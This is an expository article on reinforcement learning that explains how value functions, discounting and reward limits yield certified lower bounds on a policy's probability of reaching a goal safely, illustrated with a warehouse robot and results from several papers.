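# From value functions to guarantees: bounding the probability that a learned policy succeeds

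## Returns, values and the probability of success

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer program to make a sequence of decisions. The program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more total reward. Much of the field's mathematics concerns the *value* of a way of behaving, which is the total reward it earns on average. Someone who has to approve a robot for use around people usually wants to know the probability that it does its job and hurts nobody. Under the right conditions, a bound on the value implies a bound on that probability, but the two are easy to confuse.

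*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robotic warehouse vehicle that has to reach a loading dock without colliding with human workers, whose movements are unpredictable. Suppose that reaching the dock earns 100 points.

### The decision process

The standard model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a rule that assigns a reward to each step. For the warehouse robot, a state might record the positions of the robot and the workers and the battery's charge, and the actions might be to move one square or to wait. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Whether this holds depends partly on what the state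 records. If the state omits the direction in which a worker is walking, the worker's last few positions help to predict the next one, and the assumption fails. Adding the direction to the state corrects this.

A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action in each state. Van Roy (2024), in *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as an assignment of probabilities to actions, so a policy can act partly at random. In practice it is usually a neural network whose parameters stay fixed after training. An *episode* is one run of the policy. In the example, an episode ends when the robot reaches the dock and receives the goal reward, R = 100, or when it hits someone and receives no further reward. Any reward other than the goal reward is *incidental*, such as a few points for scanning a shelf on the way or a small penalty for using electricity.

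The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and as 0.84 after 17, so the warehouse robot would get 86 or 84 points.

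Discounting gives the robot a reason to reach the goal quickly. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* describe a similar robot, with 100 points at the goal and zero for every other move, and observe that without discounting it would receive the same 100 however long it wandered. Discounting also keeps the return finite when an episode never ends, provided that the rewards are bounded. Both texts also interpret γ as a chance of survival. After each step, the episode continues with probability γ and otherwise ends with no further reward. At γ = 0.99, the chance of stopping is 1% at every step. The real warehouse robot does not face this risk, so the discounted return describes a robot with a shorter expected life.

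The value V(s) of a policy is the expected return when an episode starts in state s and the policy chooses every action. Values in neighbouring states obey a recursion, the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = r(s) + γ · (average of V over the possible next states)

Suppose the robot is one square from the dock, and its next move takes it into the dock with probability 0.9 and into a worker with probability 0.1. Reaching the dock is worth 100 and a collision is worth 0, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the value of the square is 0.99 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0) = 89.1. The same calculation then gives the value of the square before it, and so on back to the start.

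Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a large problem, so engineers train a second neural network, the *critic*, to approximate V. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an "actor" selects actions, a critic estimates their value, and the critic's feedback guides the actor's training. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) uses "critic" more loosely, for the value function itself. The distinction matters because the policy and the environment determine V, while a critic's output also depends on the data and on how the training went, so it can be 60 where V is 40.

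### Success as an event

Success needs a definition that doesn't depend on reward. The *goal set* is the set of states in which the robot stands at the dock, and the *unsafe set* is the set of states in which it is touching a person. The *hitting time* τ is the number of steps until the robot first enters the goal set, or infinity if it never does. Pan and colleagues define the *reach-avoid event* as the set of episodes in which τ is finite and no state up to τ is unsafe. The *success probability* p is the probability of this event for a given policy and starting state.

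This definition has no deadline, so a robot that docks after a week of wandering has succeeded. An episode fails if it ends in a collision or continues forever without a collision or an arrival. A collision is final. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026), which studies the same problem of reaching one set before visiting another, uses the term *absorbing* for a set of states that the process cannot leave after entering. If the unsafe set is absorbing, an episode cannot succeed after a collision.

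The definition of success has to include both completing the task and staying within the safety budget. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran each trained policy for 10,000 episodes per setting on simulated control tasks. One policy for a simulated walking robot failed to complete the task in only 1.5% of episodes, but exceeded its safety budget in 99.8% of them. A policy can also be safe without completing the task, as when a robot never leaves its charging station.

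### Why a value is not a probability

Leave discounting aside for a moment and compare three policies for the warehouse robot.

| Policy | Success probability p | Average incidental reward | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 60 |
| B | 0 | +60 | 60 |
| C | 0.9 | −30 | 60 |

Policy A gets to the dock in 60% of episodes and earns no other reward. Policy B scans shelves for 60 points an episode and never goes near the dock. Policy C nearly always reaches the dock, but takes a long route and loses an average of 30 points for electricity. All three have a value of 60. Dividing that value by the goal reward gives 0.6, which is the right probability of success for A, but far too high for B and too low for C. The value alone can't distinguish the three policies. With a limit on the incidental reward, we can write a *conversion*, an inequality that turns a bound on a value into a bound on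 a probability.

Pan and colleagues likewise object that most methods encode the task of reaching the goal in the design of the reward, which makes success part of the return and makes it less clear what the value means.

The ambiguity appears in measurements as well as in invented tables. On a simulated navigation task with slight noise in the actions, GS and colleagues recorded a mean reward of 26.45 for a policy trained with the algorithm PPO and 21.72 for one trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a constraint on safety costs. They counted an episode as a failure if the policy did not finish the task or exceeded its safety budget. The PPO policy failed in 10.9% of episodes and the TRPO-Lagrangian policy in 3.1%. A third policy, trained with a safety-constrained version of PPO, had a mean reward of only 11.10 but also failed less often than the PPO policy, in 8.1% of episodes. The researchers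 trained only one policy per algorithm, so these figures are poor evidence about the algorithms in general. They do show that ranking policies by average reward can place a less reliable policy above a more reliable one.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The robot is guaranteed to reach the dock" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A guarantee may be a lower bound on the probability that a given policy succeeds. For example, a particular network might be guaranteed to bring the robot safely to the dock from a given starting point with probability at least 0.9. Pan and colleagues call a function that supplies such a bound a *reach-avoid probability certificate*. The bound doesn't depend on whether another policy would do better.

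Some guarantees give a condition on the rewards under which the best possible policy pursues the goal. An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-based Planning Agents*, prove such a result for a planner with an accurate model of a deterministic environment. Meeting such a condition does not ensure that a trained network will succeed. The network may be far from the best policy, and in a random environment even the best policy may often fail. If a locked shutter blocks the only route to the dock on 30 days out of 100, no policy has a success probability above 0.7, however large the reward for reaching the dock.

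The claim may also be a statement of statistical confidence, such as "95% confident that p is at least 0.99". Here 0.99 is a lower bound on the robot's probability of success, and 95% is the reliability of the procedure that produced that bound.

Suppose that an inspector runs 299 independent test episodes and all of them succeed. If the true p were 0.99, a clean run of that length would have a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, and for any smaller p it would be rarer still. An inspector who announces "p is at least 0.99" only after 299 straight successes will therefore pass a substandard robot less than 5% of the time. The *Clopper–Pearson* bound extends this reasoning to test runs that include some failures. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general requirement as a formula, which for success probabilities reads

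Pr[p ≥ p̃] ≥ 1 − β

where p̃ is the lower bound computed from the test episodes and 1 − β is the confidence level. The random quantity inside the brackets is p̃, which would come out differently in another batch of tests. The success probability p is a fixed number that nobody knows.

The confidence level and the lower bound on p can be set separately. The inspector needs 459 straight successes to be 99% confident that p is at least 0.99, and 2,995 to be 95% confident that it is at least 0.999. Small test runs give only weak bounds. By the same arithmetic, 20 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the failure probability, and 50 trials give 5.8%.

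Van Roy distinguishes *aleatoric* uncertainty, the unpredictability that remains even when the probabilities are known, such as whether a worker will step into the aisle, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is ignorance of the probabilities. More testing reduces epistemic uncertainty but does not make the robot safer.

GS and colleagues required a failure probability of at most 5%, at 90% confidence. One policy on a driving task failed in 4.60% of its 10,000 episodes, but it did not pass because the upper bound on its failure probability was 5.10%. The bound was that high because the researchers were testing nine noise settings and had corrected for the number of tests. Without the correction, the 90% bound would have been about 4.9% and the policy would have passed, even though its failure probability would have been the same.

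### Tight, loose and vacuous bounds

A lower bound on a probability can be correct but useless. If a policy succeeds with probability 0.6, a lower bound of 0.6 is *tight*, meaning equal to the true probability, and a lower bound of 0.2 is *loose*. A lower bound of 0 or −0.4 is *vacuous*, because it holds for every policy. Pan and colleagues require only that a certificate never exceed the success probability, so the function that equals zero everywhere qualifies. Knowing that a policy has a certificate is therefore uninformative without knowing the certificate's value.

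The PPO policy from the navigation task had bounds on both its failure probability and its expected reward, computed from the same 10,000 episodes. Counting failures gave an upper bound of 11.6% on the failure probability, and so a lower bound of 88.4% on the success probability, close to the observed success rate of 89.1%. For the expected reward, GS and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that an episode's total reward lies within a known range and becomes looser in proportion to the width of that range. The mean reward was 26.45, but the lower bound was −273.54. The formula implies a range of about 20,000 points, whereas the outcome of an episode, success or failure, has a range of 1. The reward bound is valid, but any bound on the success probability derived from it would be vacuous.

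## Values that are themselves success probabilities, and the effect of discounting

The warehouse robot's value was hard to interpret because it combined docking with shelf-scanning and electricity. Suppose instead that the robot earns 1 point for reaching the dock and nothing for anything else, without discounting. The return of an episode is then 1 if the robot docks without hitting anyone and 0 otherwise. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so the value V equals the success probability p from every starting state.

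### Calculating the probability

With these rewards, V is 1 at the dock and 0 after a collision. In every other state it obeys

V(s) = the average of V over the possible next states

The robot's chance of success from a square is the average of its chances from the possible next squares, weighted by how likely it is to move to each one.

Take three squares on the way to the dock. From the *aisle*, the robot always drives on to the *crossing*. From the crossing, it gets to the *approach* with probability 0.6, backs up into the aisle with probability 0.25, and hits someone with probability 0.15. From the approach, it docks with probability 0.9 and hits someone with probability 0.1. The equations are

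V(approach) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

V(aisle) = V(crossing)

V(crossing) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.25 × V(aisle) + 0.15 × 0

Substituting V(crossing) for V(aisle) in the last line gives 0.75 × V(crossing) = 0.54, so V is 0.72 at both the crossing and the aisle. A direct calculation gives the same answer. The robot may back up any number of times, but it eventually leaves the crossing for good. It is four times as likely to leave for the approach as to hit someone, so it reaches the approach with probability 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

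### Loops and false solutions

These equations can also have wrong solutions. Suppose that at the crossing, instead of hitting someone, the robot has a 0.15 probability of taking a wrong turn into a storeroom, where it drives back and forth between two squares forever. It never docks from there, so the success probability is 0 in the storeroom and still 0.72 at the crossing.

The Bellman equation for the storeroom requires only that the two squares have the same value, so 0 and 1 both satisfy it. If both squares have the value 1, the equation for the crossing becomes V = 0.54 + 0.25 × V + 0.15, which gives V = 0.92. This solution satisfies every equation but overstates the success probability by 20 percentage points. It is instead the probability that the robot never hits anyone, since the robot can collide only at the approach, with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

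The success probability is always the smallest non-negative solution. If we start with a guess of 0 everywhere except at the dock and apply the equation repeatedly, the number at each square after k rounds is the probability of docking within k steps, which rises towards p as k grows. Any other non-negative solution is at least as large as the initial guess. Averaging preserves that order in every round, so the other solution is also at least as large as p. Starting with a guess of 1 in the storeroom leads to 0.92 instead. A critic that learns undiscounted values from experience has the same problem. If its initial output in the storeroom is 1, driving back and forth produces no data that would lower it.

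The Bellman equation has no false solutions if every episode ends. In *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model*, Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) study undiscounted problems in which a policy incurs a cost at each step until it reaches a goal. They call a policy *proper* if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and they cite a 1991 result by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis that the Bellman equation of a proper policy has exactly one solution.

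The warehouse robot can collide, so its policy is not proper, but the same reasoning works if a collision counts as another way for an episode to end. The difference between any two solutions is zero at the dock and after a collision. Everywhere else it equals its average one step later, and therefore its average k steps later. So it cannot exceed its largest value multiplied by the probability that the episode is still running after k steps. If there are finitely many states and that probability shrinks to zero from each of them as k grows, the two solutions are the same.

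### What discounting takes away

Discounting also removes the false solutions. At γ = 0.99, going once around the storeroom loop gives V = 0.99² × V, so V must be 0. But V then no longer equals p.

A successful episode now has a return of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps to the dock, and a failed episode has a return of 0. Hence

V = E[γ^τ; success]

where E is the average over all episodes, with failures counted as zero. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, use this identity in a method of exploration, in which a program chooses its own practice goals and favours those that it has seldom visited but is able to reach. The value V is their measure of how reachable a goal is, and a goal that no policy can reach has V = 0.

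Since γ^τ is never more than 1, V is never more than p, so an exact discounted value of this kind is a lower bound on the success probability for any discount factor. In the original three-square example, γ = 0.99 gives values of 0.694 in the aisle, 0.701 at the crossing and 0.891 at the approach, compared with success probabilities of 0.72, 0.72 and 0.9.

If every success comes within T steps, there is also an upper bound. Each success then contributes at least γ^T, so V is at least γ^T × p, and

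V ≤ p ≤ V/γ^T

A policy that always docks in exactly 20 steps has V = 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. The lower bound certifies a success probability of only 82% for a policy that never fails. Slower policies fare much worse, as the values of some policies that always succeed show:

| Steps to the dock | V at γ = 0.99 | V at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.606 |

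At γ = 0.99, the discounted value of a guaranteed success halves for about every 69 steps needed to reach it, so the bound for the 500-step policy, though correct, is nearly vacuous.

An engineer may know the average length of an episode but not the longest possible one. That is enough to limit the gap between V and p. Because γ^τ is at least 1 − (1 − γ)τ, a success that takes τ steps loses at most (1 − γ)τ to discounting, and so

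p − V ≤ (1 − γ) × (expected number of steps in an episode)

An episode that starts in the aisle lasts 3.47 steps on average, so the gap is at most 0.035. The actual gap is 0.026. For the 20-step policy, the gap is at most 0.2, and the actual gap is 0.182.

If γ is the probability that the robot gets through each step without breaking down, the discounted value equals the probability that it docks before it hits someone or breaks down. At γ = 0.99, a robot following the policy that takes 20 steps would break down on the way in 18% of episodes.

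The difference between V and p matters for training as well as for certification. One policy might always dock in 100 steps, while another docks in 10 steps half the time and otherwise hits someone. At γ = 0.99, the reliable policy has a value of 0.366 and the dangerous one 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.452, so an algorithm that maximises the discounted value will choose the dangerous policy.

In a deterministic environment, this conflict does not arise from a given starting state, because each policy either succeeds for certain or fails for certain. The highest value therefore belongs to the quickest safe route. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) seek such a route in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They train a backup policy to return a deterministic system to a small region where they have already proved that it can stay safe. The policy has a fixed time to get there, so a faster policy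 can rescue the system from more states. The fastest safe return is the optimum of the value function they use for training.

A discount factor closer to 1 narrows the gap. Pan and colleagues cite a theorem by their coauthor Bai Xue, which implies that for any threshold strictly below p, some γ below 1 gives a value at or above the threshold. Certifying a 95% success probability takes a γ of about 0.9975 for the 20-step policy and about 0.9999 for the 500-step policy.

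A higher γ can make training worse. Pan and colleagues ran their baseline algorithms at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, and performance was significantly worse at 0.999. Letting the training procedure choose γ does not help either, because a γ near zero also satisfies the Bellman equation but drives the value to zero everywhere except at the goal.

### Success before a deadline

The success probability p counts reaching the goal at any time, but a warehouse operator usually has a deadline. The discounted value contains some information about time, which Yang and colleagues use to bound the probability of reaching the goal within n steps. Because a collision ends the episode and leaves τ infinite, this event is simply τ ≤ n.

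An episode that meets the deadline contributes at most 1 to V. An episode that misses it contributes at most γ^(n+1), because it either succeeds at step n + 1 or later, or never succeeds and contributes nothing. Writing q for the probability of meeting the deadline,

V ≤ q + (1 − q) × γ^(n+1)

Solving for q gives

P(τ ≤ n) ≥ (V − γ^(n+1)) / (1 − γ^(n+1))

Yang and colleagues derive this inequality in their proof and then state a simpler, weaker version without the denominator.

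For the policy that always docks in 20 steps, V = 0.818 at γ = 0.99. With a deadline of n = 20, the formula guarantees only a success probability of at least 4.3%, although the robot always docks on time. The bound rises to 71.4% at n = 100 and approaches V, or 81.8%, as n grows. The weaker version gives 0.8% at n = 20 and 45.6% at n = 100.

The bound is so low at n = 20 because a policy that always takes 21 steps never meets the deadline but still has a value of 0.810, almost as high as 0.818. A single discounted value cannot distinguish arrivals at step 20 from those at step 21, so the bound is useful only for deadlines well beyond the typical arrival time.

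Yang and colleagues suggest choosing n large enough that γ^(n+1) is at most half of V, so the probability of success within n steps is at least V/2. For V = 0.818, this gives a probability of at least 41% of success within 88 steps. The full formula gives at least 69% for the same deadline.

The bound is exact only when both inequalities in the derivation hold with equality. This requires every episode that meets the deadline to start at the dock, and every other episode to dock at exactly step n + 1. If the robot starts on a fixed square outside the dock, this happens only when its policy always takes exactly n + 1 steps to dock, and both sides of the bound are then zero.

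The bound improves slightly when the robot starts outside the dock. The robot then needs at least one step to get there, so an episode that meets the deadline contributes at most γ rather than 1. The denominator becomes γ − γ^(n+1), and the bound at n = 100 rises from 71.4% to 72.6%.

Raising γ to 0.999 barely improves the bound for short deadlines. The 20-step policy has V = 0.980, and the formula gives a lower bound of 4.7% at n = 20 and 79.4% at n = 100. As γ approaches 1, the bound for this policy approaches 1 − 20/(n + 1), or 4.8% and 80.2%. This limit is *Markov's inequality*. If a non-negative quantity has average d, it reaches m with probability at most d/m, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above d.

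### Expected time and exponential tails

Markov's inequality uses the expected time from one starting state. A limit on the expected time from every state gives a far stronger result.

Suppose that each step costs something. The *cost-to-go* of a state is the expected total cost from there until the goal, and if every step costs 1, it is the expected number of steps. Tarbouriech and colleagues use a lemma from work on the same kind of problem by Rosenberg and colleagues (2020). If a policy is proper and its cost-to-go is at most d from every state, then the probability that the total cost exceeds m is at most

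2e^(−m/(4d))

With d = 10 and m = 400, this is 2e^(−10), or about 0.009%. Markov's inequality at the starting state gives 10/400, or 2.5%, which is about 275 times as large.

Suppose every step costs 1 and the robot's expected remaining time is at most 10 steps from every square. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the robot is still on its way after 20 steps is at most one half. If it is, the same bound applies again from the square it has reached. Each further block of 20 steps therefore at least halves the probability, so after 400 steps, or 20 blocks, it is at most 2^-20, which is less than one in a million.

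This gives a bound of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, which is even smaller than the lemma's. The lemma's constants have to cover unequal costs as well, where one expensive step can overshoot the end of a block. With d = 10, the three bounds on the probability of exceeding m are:

| m | Markov's inequality | Lemma, 2e^(−m/(4d)) | Halving every 20 steps (each step costs 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 57% | 25% |
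| 100 | 10% | 16% | 3.1% |
| 200 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 0.009% | 0.0001% |

The lemma is worse than Markov's inequality until m is about 13 times d, so it is a tool for long deadlines.

The exponential bound can fail if the limit on the expected time holds only at the start. For example, a robot might dock in one step in 39 episodes out of 40, but take a wrong turn into a tunnel in the other and need 361 steps in all. It averages 10 steps, yet it needs at least 361 with probability 2.5%, close to the 2.8% that Markov's inequality allows. The expected remaining time at the tunnel's entrance is 360 steps, so d must be at least 360 to bound the expected time from every square. With d = 360 and m = 361, the lemma's bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

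Tarbouriech and colleagues compare the exponential decay to discounting. The bound on the probability that an episode is still running shrinks by a constant factor per step, much as γ^t does, but this factor depends on the policy and the environment and is not chosen in advance. When costs vary, the result can be converted into a number of steps using the smallest step cost, c_min, because a total cost of m allows at most m/c_min steps.

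The lemma assumes a proper policy, for which p = 1, so it limits only how long success takes. For a robot that can collide, the same argument limits the length of an episode, whether it ends at the dock or in a collision, and a separate argument must establish the success probability. Suppose p is at least 0.95 and the expected remaining length of an episode is at most 10 steps from every square. Then at most 0.009% of episodes are still running after 400 steps, so the robot docks within 400 steps with probability at least 94.99%.

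### A certificate designed for training

Pan and colleagues wanted to train policies that reach a goal safely with at least a required probability and otherwise keep costs low. The discounted value with a reward of 1 at the goal is one of their reach-avoid probability certificates, but they found it a poor training signal. The reward is zero everywhere except at the goal, so a critic learns nothing until the policy happens to succeed. Meanwhile, a policy also trained to save energy may learn to stay near its starting position.

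They therefore propose a different equation, in which low numbers are good. Choose a positive constant M. A function g equals −M in the goal set and is positive everywhere else, and a function h equals M in the unsafe set and −M everywhere else. Write U for the function that solves

U(s) = max{ h(s), min{ g(s), γ × (average of U over the possible next states) } }

U is −M at the dock and M after a collision. On any other square, U equals γ times the average over the next squares if that average is negative. If the average is positive, U is at most g. An engineer can make g vary between squares, for example by having it grow with the distance to the dock, which gives the critic something to learn before the first success. Discounting ensures that the equation has exactly one solution.

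The certificate is the quantity −U/M. Wherever U is negative,

p ≥ −U(s)/M

This holds because, when the robot starts from a square with negative U, −U/M at each step equals γ times its average at the next step, until the robot docks, hits someone, or enters a square where U is zero or positive. At that point −U/M is 1 if the robot has docked and at most 0 otherwise. So at the starting square, −U/M is at most the average of γ^τ over episodes, with failures counted as zero. That average is the ordinary discounted value V, which is at most p.

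The same argument shows that −U/M is never a tighter bound than V at the same discount factor, and it can be much looser. In the three-square example, −U/M at the approach is 0.99 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.792, because the collision counts as −1 rather than 0. At the aisle, −U/M is 0.42, compared with a discounted value of 0.694 and a success probability of 0.72.

The new equation did train much better policies. Pan and colleagues compared the two equations on simulated control tasks, with the same number of training iterations, and measured how often the resulting policies reached the goal safely:

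| Task | Discounted value | Max-min equation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Hopper | 32.2% | 94.3% |
| Safety HalfCheetah | 43.9% | 79.9% |
| PointGoal | 45.3% | 78.2% |
| FixedWing | 47.1% | 87.6% |

The max-min equation is therefore the better training signal, even though the ordinary discounted value gives a bound at least as tight for any fixed policy.

Pan and colleagues also correct for discounting in both sets of policies. They define a *compensation factor* φ, the average of γ^τ over successful episodes only. The ordinary discounted value V is exactly φ × p, so dividing V by φ gives p. In the aisle, φ is 0.964 and V is 0.694, so p is 0.694/0.964 = 0.72. They apply the same correction to the max-min equation, estimating the success probability as −U/(Mφ). In the aisle this estimate is only 0.44, because the correction undoes the discounting but not the subtraction for collisions.

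Pan and colleagues state that the corrected figure is not a certified bound. It would be one if U and φ were exact, because −U/M is at most V, and V is φ × p. But φ has no Bellman equation, and they train a separate network to estimate it from the policy's successful episodes. If that estimate is too low, the corrected figure can exceed p. For example, if a policy succeeds with probability 0.7 and always takes 100 steps when it does, then at γ = 0.99 φ is 0.366 and the discounted value is 0.256. Dividing 0.256 by an estimate of 0.30 for φ gives a success probability of 0.85 instead of 0.7.

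They tested the correction on FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent has to cross ice without falling into a hole. Using the ordinary discounted value, they plotted the true success probability beside the estimates with and without φ. The uncorrected estimate was too low, and the corrected one was considerably closer to the truth. They report this result only as a graph. V/φ equals p when V and φ are both exact, so the test shows that a network can learn φ well enough on a small problem. It does not cover the max-min equation, where collisions introduce an error that φ cannot remove.

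The larger experiments used the full training algorithm, RAPCPO, which groups states by whether the corrected estimate meets the required probability of success. In states where it does, the algorithm reduces costs while trying not to reduce the chance of success. In the others, it only tries to raise that chance. Without φ, discounting would put many good states in the wrong group. Even at the algorithm's discount factor of 0.999, a policy that always succeeds in 700 steps has an uncorrected bound of just under 0.5, so it would fail a requirement of 50%. In the ablation tests, policies trained with φ had lower costs than those trained without it and still reached the goal often enough.

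The researchers set the required probability to 0.5 and ran the algorithm on tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. On PointGoal, 78.5% of RAPCPO's episodes succeeded, compared with 62.3% for RC-PPO, an earlier method for deterministic environments, after the same number of iterations. On FixedWing the figures were 88.7% and 74.0%. Both tasks are deterministic. The Hopper and HalfCheetah tasks add 10% random noise to the actions, and RAPCPO's average costs there were 43.2 and 42.7. Sauté had the next lowest average costs, 56.9 and 51.4.

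Low cost alone is weak evidence that a policy is good, because a policy can save energy by failing. Sauté's successful Hopper episodes had an average cost of 47.5, and its other episodes averaged 63.9. Its overall average of 56.9 implies that only about 43% of its episodes succeeded.

The required probability only loosely controlled the success rate. With a requirement of 50%, RAPCPO's Hopper policy succeeded in about 94% of episodes, partly because the algorithm keeps trying to improve success in states that already meet the requirement. Setting the requirement to zero barely changed the policy. Settings from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, and settings from 0.8 to 1.0 raised the cost sharply for little further gain. Pan and colleagues measured all of these success rates by running the finished policies, and for the MuJoCo tasks they do not report the certified bound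 −U/M alongside them. Their results are therefore evidence that the equation trains good policies, but not that its bound is tight enough to certify them.

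## From a mixed return to a success probability: the inequality and the goal ratio

Engineers rarely reward a robot for success alone. If the warehouse robot also earns points for scanning shelves, bounding its success probability requires a limit on how many points it can earn in an episode without succeeding.

Suppose the robot's value is 80, a successful episode returns at most 100 points, and a failed one returns at most 50. If the robot succeeded in only half of its episodes, its average return could not exceed 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75, which is less than 80. The highest possible average rises to 80 at a success rate of 60%, so the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.6.

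### The general conversion

Let b be an upper limit on the return of a successful episode and a an upper limit on the return of a failed one, with a below b. Since V is the average return,

V ≤ p × b + (1 − p) × a

Solving for p gives

p ≥ (V − a) / (b − a)

This is Markov's inequality in another form. The *shortfall* of an episode is b minus its return. It is never negative, its average is b − V, and in a failed episode it is at least b − a. By Markov's inequality, the shortfall reaches b − a with probability at most (b − V)/(b − a), so the failure probability is also at most (b − V)/(b − a). Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound on p.

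This is the strongest bound that follows from V, a and b alone. If V lies between a and b, a policy could return b with probability (V − a)/(b − a) and exactly a otherwise. That policy would have value V, so any higher bound would be false for it.

The deadline bound of Yang and colleagues is the special case with b = 1 and a = γ^(n+1).

### The goal ratio

To use the conversion, an engineer needs values for a and b. Suppose each step gives at most r_max ≥ 0 points of incidental reward. If every step gives this maximum forever, the discounted total is S = r_max/(1 − γ), the *incidental ceiling*. For example, S is 50 when γ = 0.99 and r_max = 0.5. A failed episode never includes the goal reward, so a = S.

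A successful episode collects incidental reward for τ steps and then the goal reward R, discounted by γ^τ. The first τ steps contribute at most (1 − γ^τ) × S, so

return ≤ (1 − γ^τ) × S + γ^τ × R

The right-hand side is a weighted average of S and R. If R is larger than S, it cannot exceed R, so b = R. In the example, putting off docking by one step gains the robot at most half a point from scanning and costs it 1% of the 100 points at the dock. With these two limits, the conversion becomes

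p ≥ (V − S) / (R − S)

Dividing the top and bottom by S expresses the bound in terms of the *goal ratio* ρ = R/S:

p ≥ (ρV/R − 1) / (ρ − 1)

For a robot with V = 80 and R = 100, the bound depends on the ratio as follows:

| Goal ratio ρ | Incidental ceiling S | Most a step can pay at γ = 0.99 | Lower bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
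| 1.25 | 80 | 0.8 | 0 |

Without incidental reward, the bound is V/R. A finite ratio lowers it by (1 − V/R)/(ρ − 1), which is only two percentage points at a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 1.25, the bound is vacuous because the robot could earn its entire value by scanning shelves alone. When the value is higher, the bound remains useful at lower ratios. With V = 95, it is 0.90 at a ratio of 2 and 0.75 at 1.25.

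The result also works with deadlines. Write B for the bound (V − S)/(R − S). An episode that misses a deadline of n steps returns at most S + γ^(n+1) × (R − S), and the general conversion then gives

P(success within n steps) ≥ (B − γ^(n+1)) / (1 − γ^(n+1))

This is the earlier deadline formula with B in place of V. For B = 0.6 and γ = 0.99, it guarantees a 53.9% chance of success within 200 steps.

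### A looser version and a test

Brindise, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *What are my options?*, prove a similar bound for a program that offers a human operator several routes. The program divides the map into *corridors* and trains a policy for each one. Leaving the corridor ends the episode with no further reward. At the far edge of the corridor, the agent receives the value that the best overall policy would have from there. They bound the probability of reaching that edge because a policy that gets there in 1% of runs can still have an acceptable value if the reward is large enough.

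Their bound is

p ≥ (V − S) / (γ^d × R)

where R is the largest reward on the edge and d is a number of steps that every route to the edge needs at least. The proof lets a successful episode earn the whole incidental ceiling and the goal reward too, although an agent that reaches the goal has to stop collecting. For V = 80, R = 100, S = 50 and d = 0, the result is 0.3 instead of 0.6. The weighted average above gives a tighter version:

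p ≥ (V − S) / (γ^d × (R − S))

If the dock is at least 10 steps away, this raises the warehouse robot's bound from 0.60 to 0.66.

Brindise and colleagues tested their bound on a 10-by-10 version of FrozenLake, in which the agent moves as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips to one side. They ran the policies for two corridors 500 times each:

| Corridor | Lower bound | Observed success rate |
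|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.1% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 72.6% |

Both bounds hold, but the corridor with the smaller bound has the higher success rate. A lower bound that meets a required level can support approving a policy, but comparing two lower bounds does not show which policy is better.

Part of the slack arises because the formula combines the distance to the nearest edge square with the reward on the best edge square, even if these are different squares. In the first corridor, the nearest edge square is 15 moves from the start, while the goal of the whole game, also on the edge, is 18 moves away.

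### What happens when a premise fails

The bound requires a known upper limit on the incidental reward. If a robot could find 8,000 points' worth of shelves in one episode out of 100, it could have a value of 80 without ever docking. No lower limit is needed, because penalties of any size leave the bound valid, although they loosen it by reducing V. Policy C from the first section docks in 90% of episodes and loses 30 points on average, so its value is 60 and its bound is at most 0.6.

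The ceiling S is often higher than the return a failed episode can reach. Suppose the warehouse has 20 shelves, and the robot gets half a point only the first time it scans each one. A failed episode then returns at most 10 points instead of 50. The limit of half a point per step still applies, so a successful episode still returns at most 100. With a = 10 and b = 100, the bound for V = 80 is 0.78 instead of 0.60. Working out the maximum return of a failed episode may therefore improve the bound as much as a fivefold increase in the goal ratio would.

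The episode also must end when the robot reaches the goal. If the robot continues scanning after it docks, a success can return up to R + S, and the bound for V = 80 and S = 50 falls to 0.3. If the dock gives 100 points at every step the robot stands there, a single episode can return 10,000 points at γ = 0.99, so a robot that docks in fewer than 1% of episodes can have a value of 80. Yang and colleagues also assume that the episode ends at the goal. Without this assumption, their value measures discounted visits to the goal, which can add up to more than 1.

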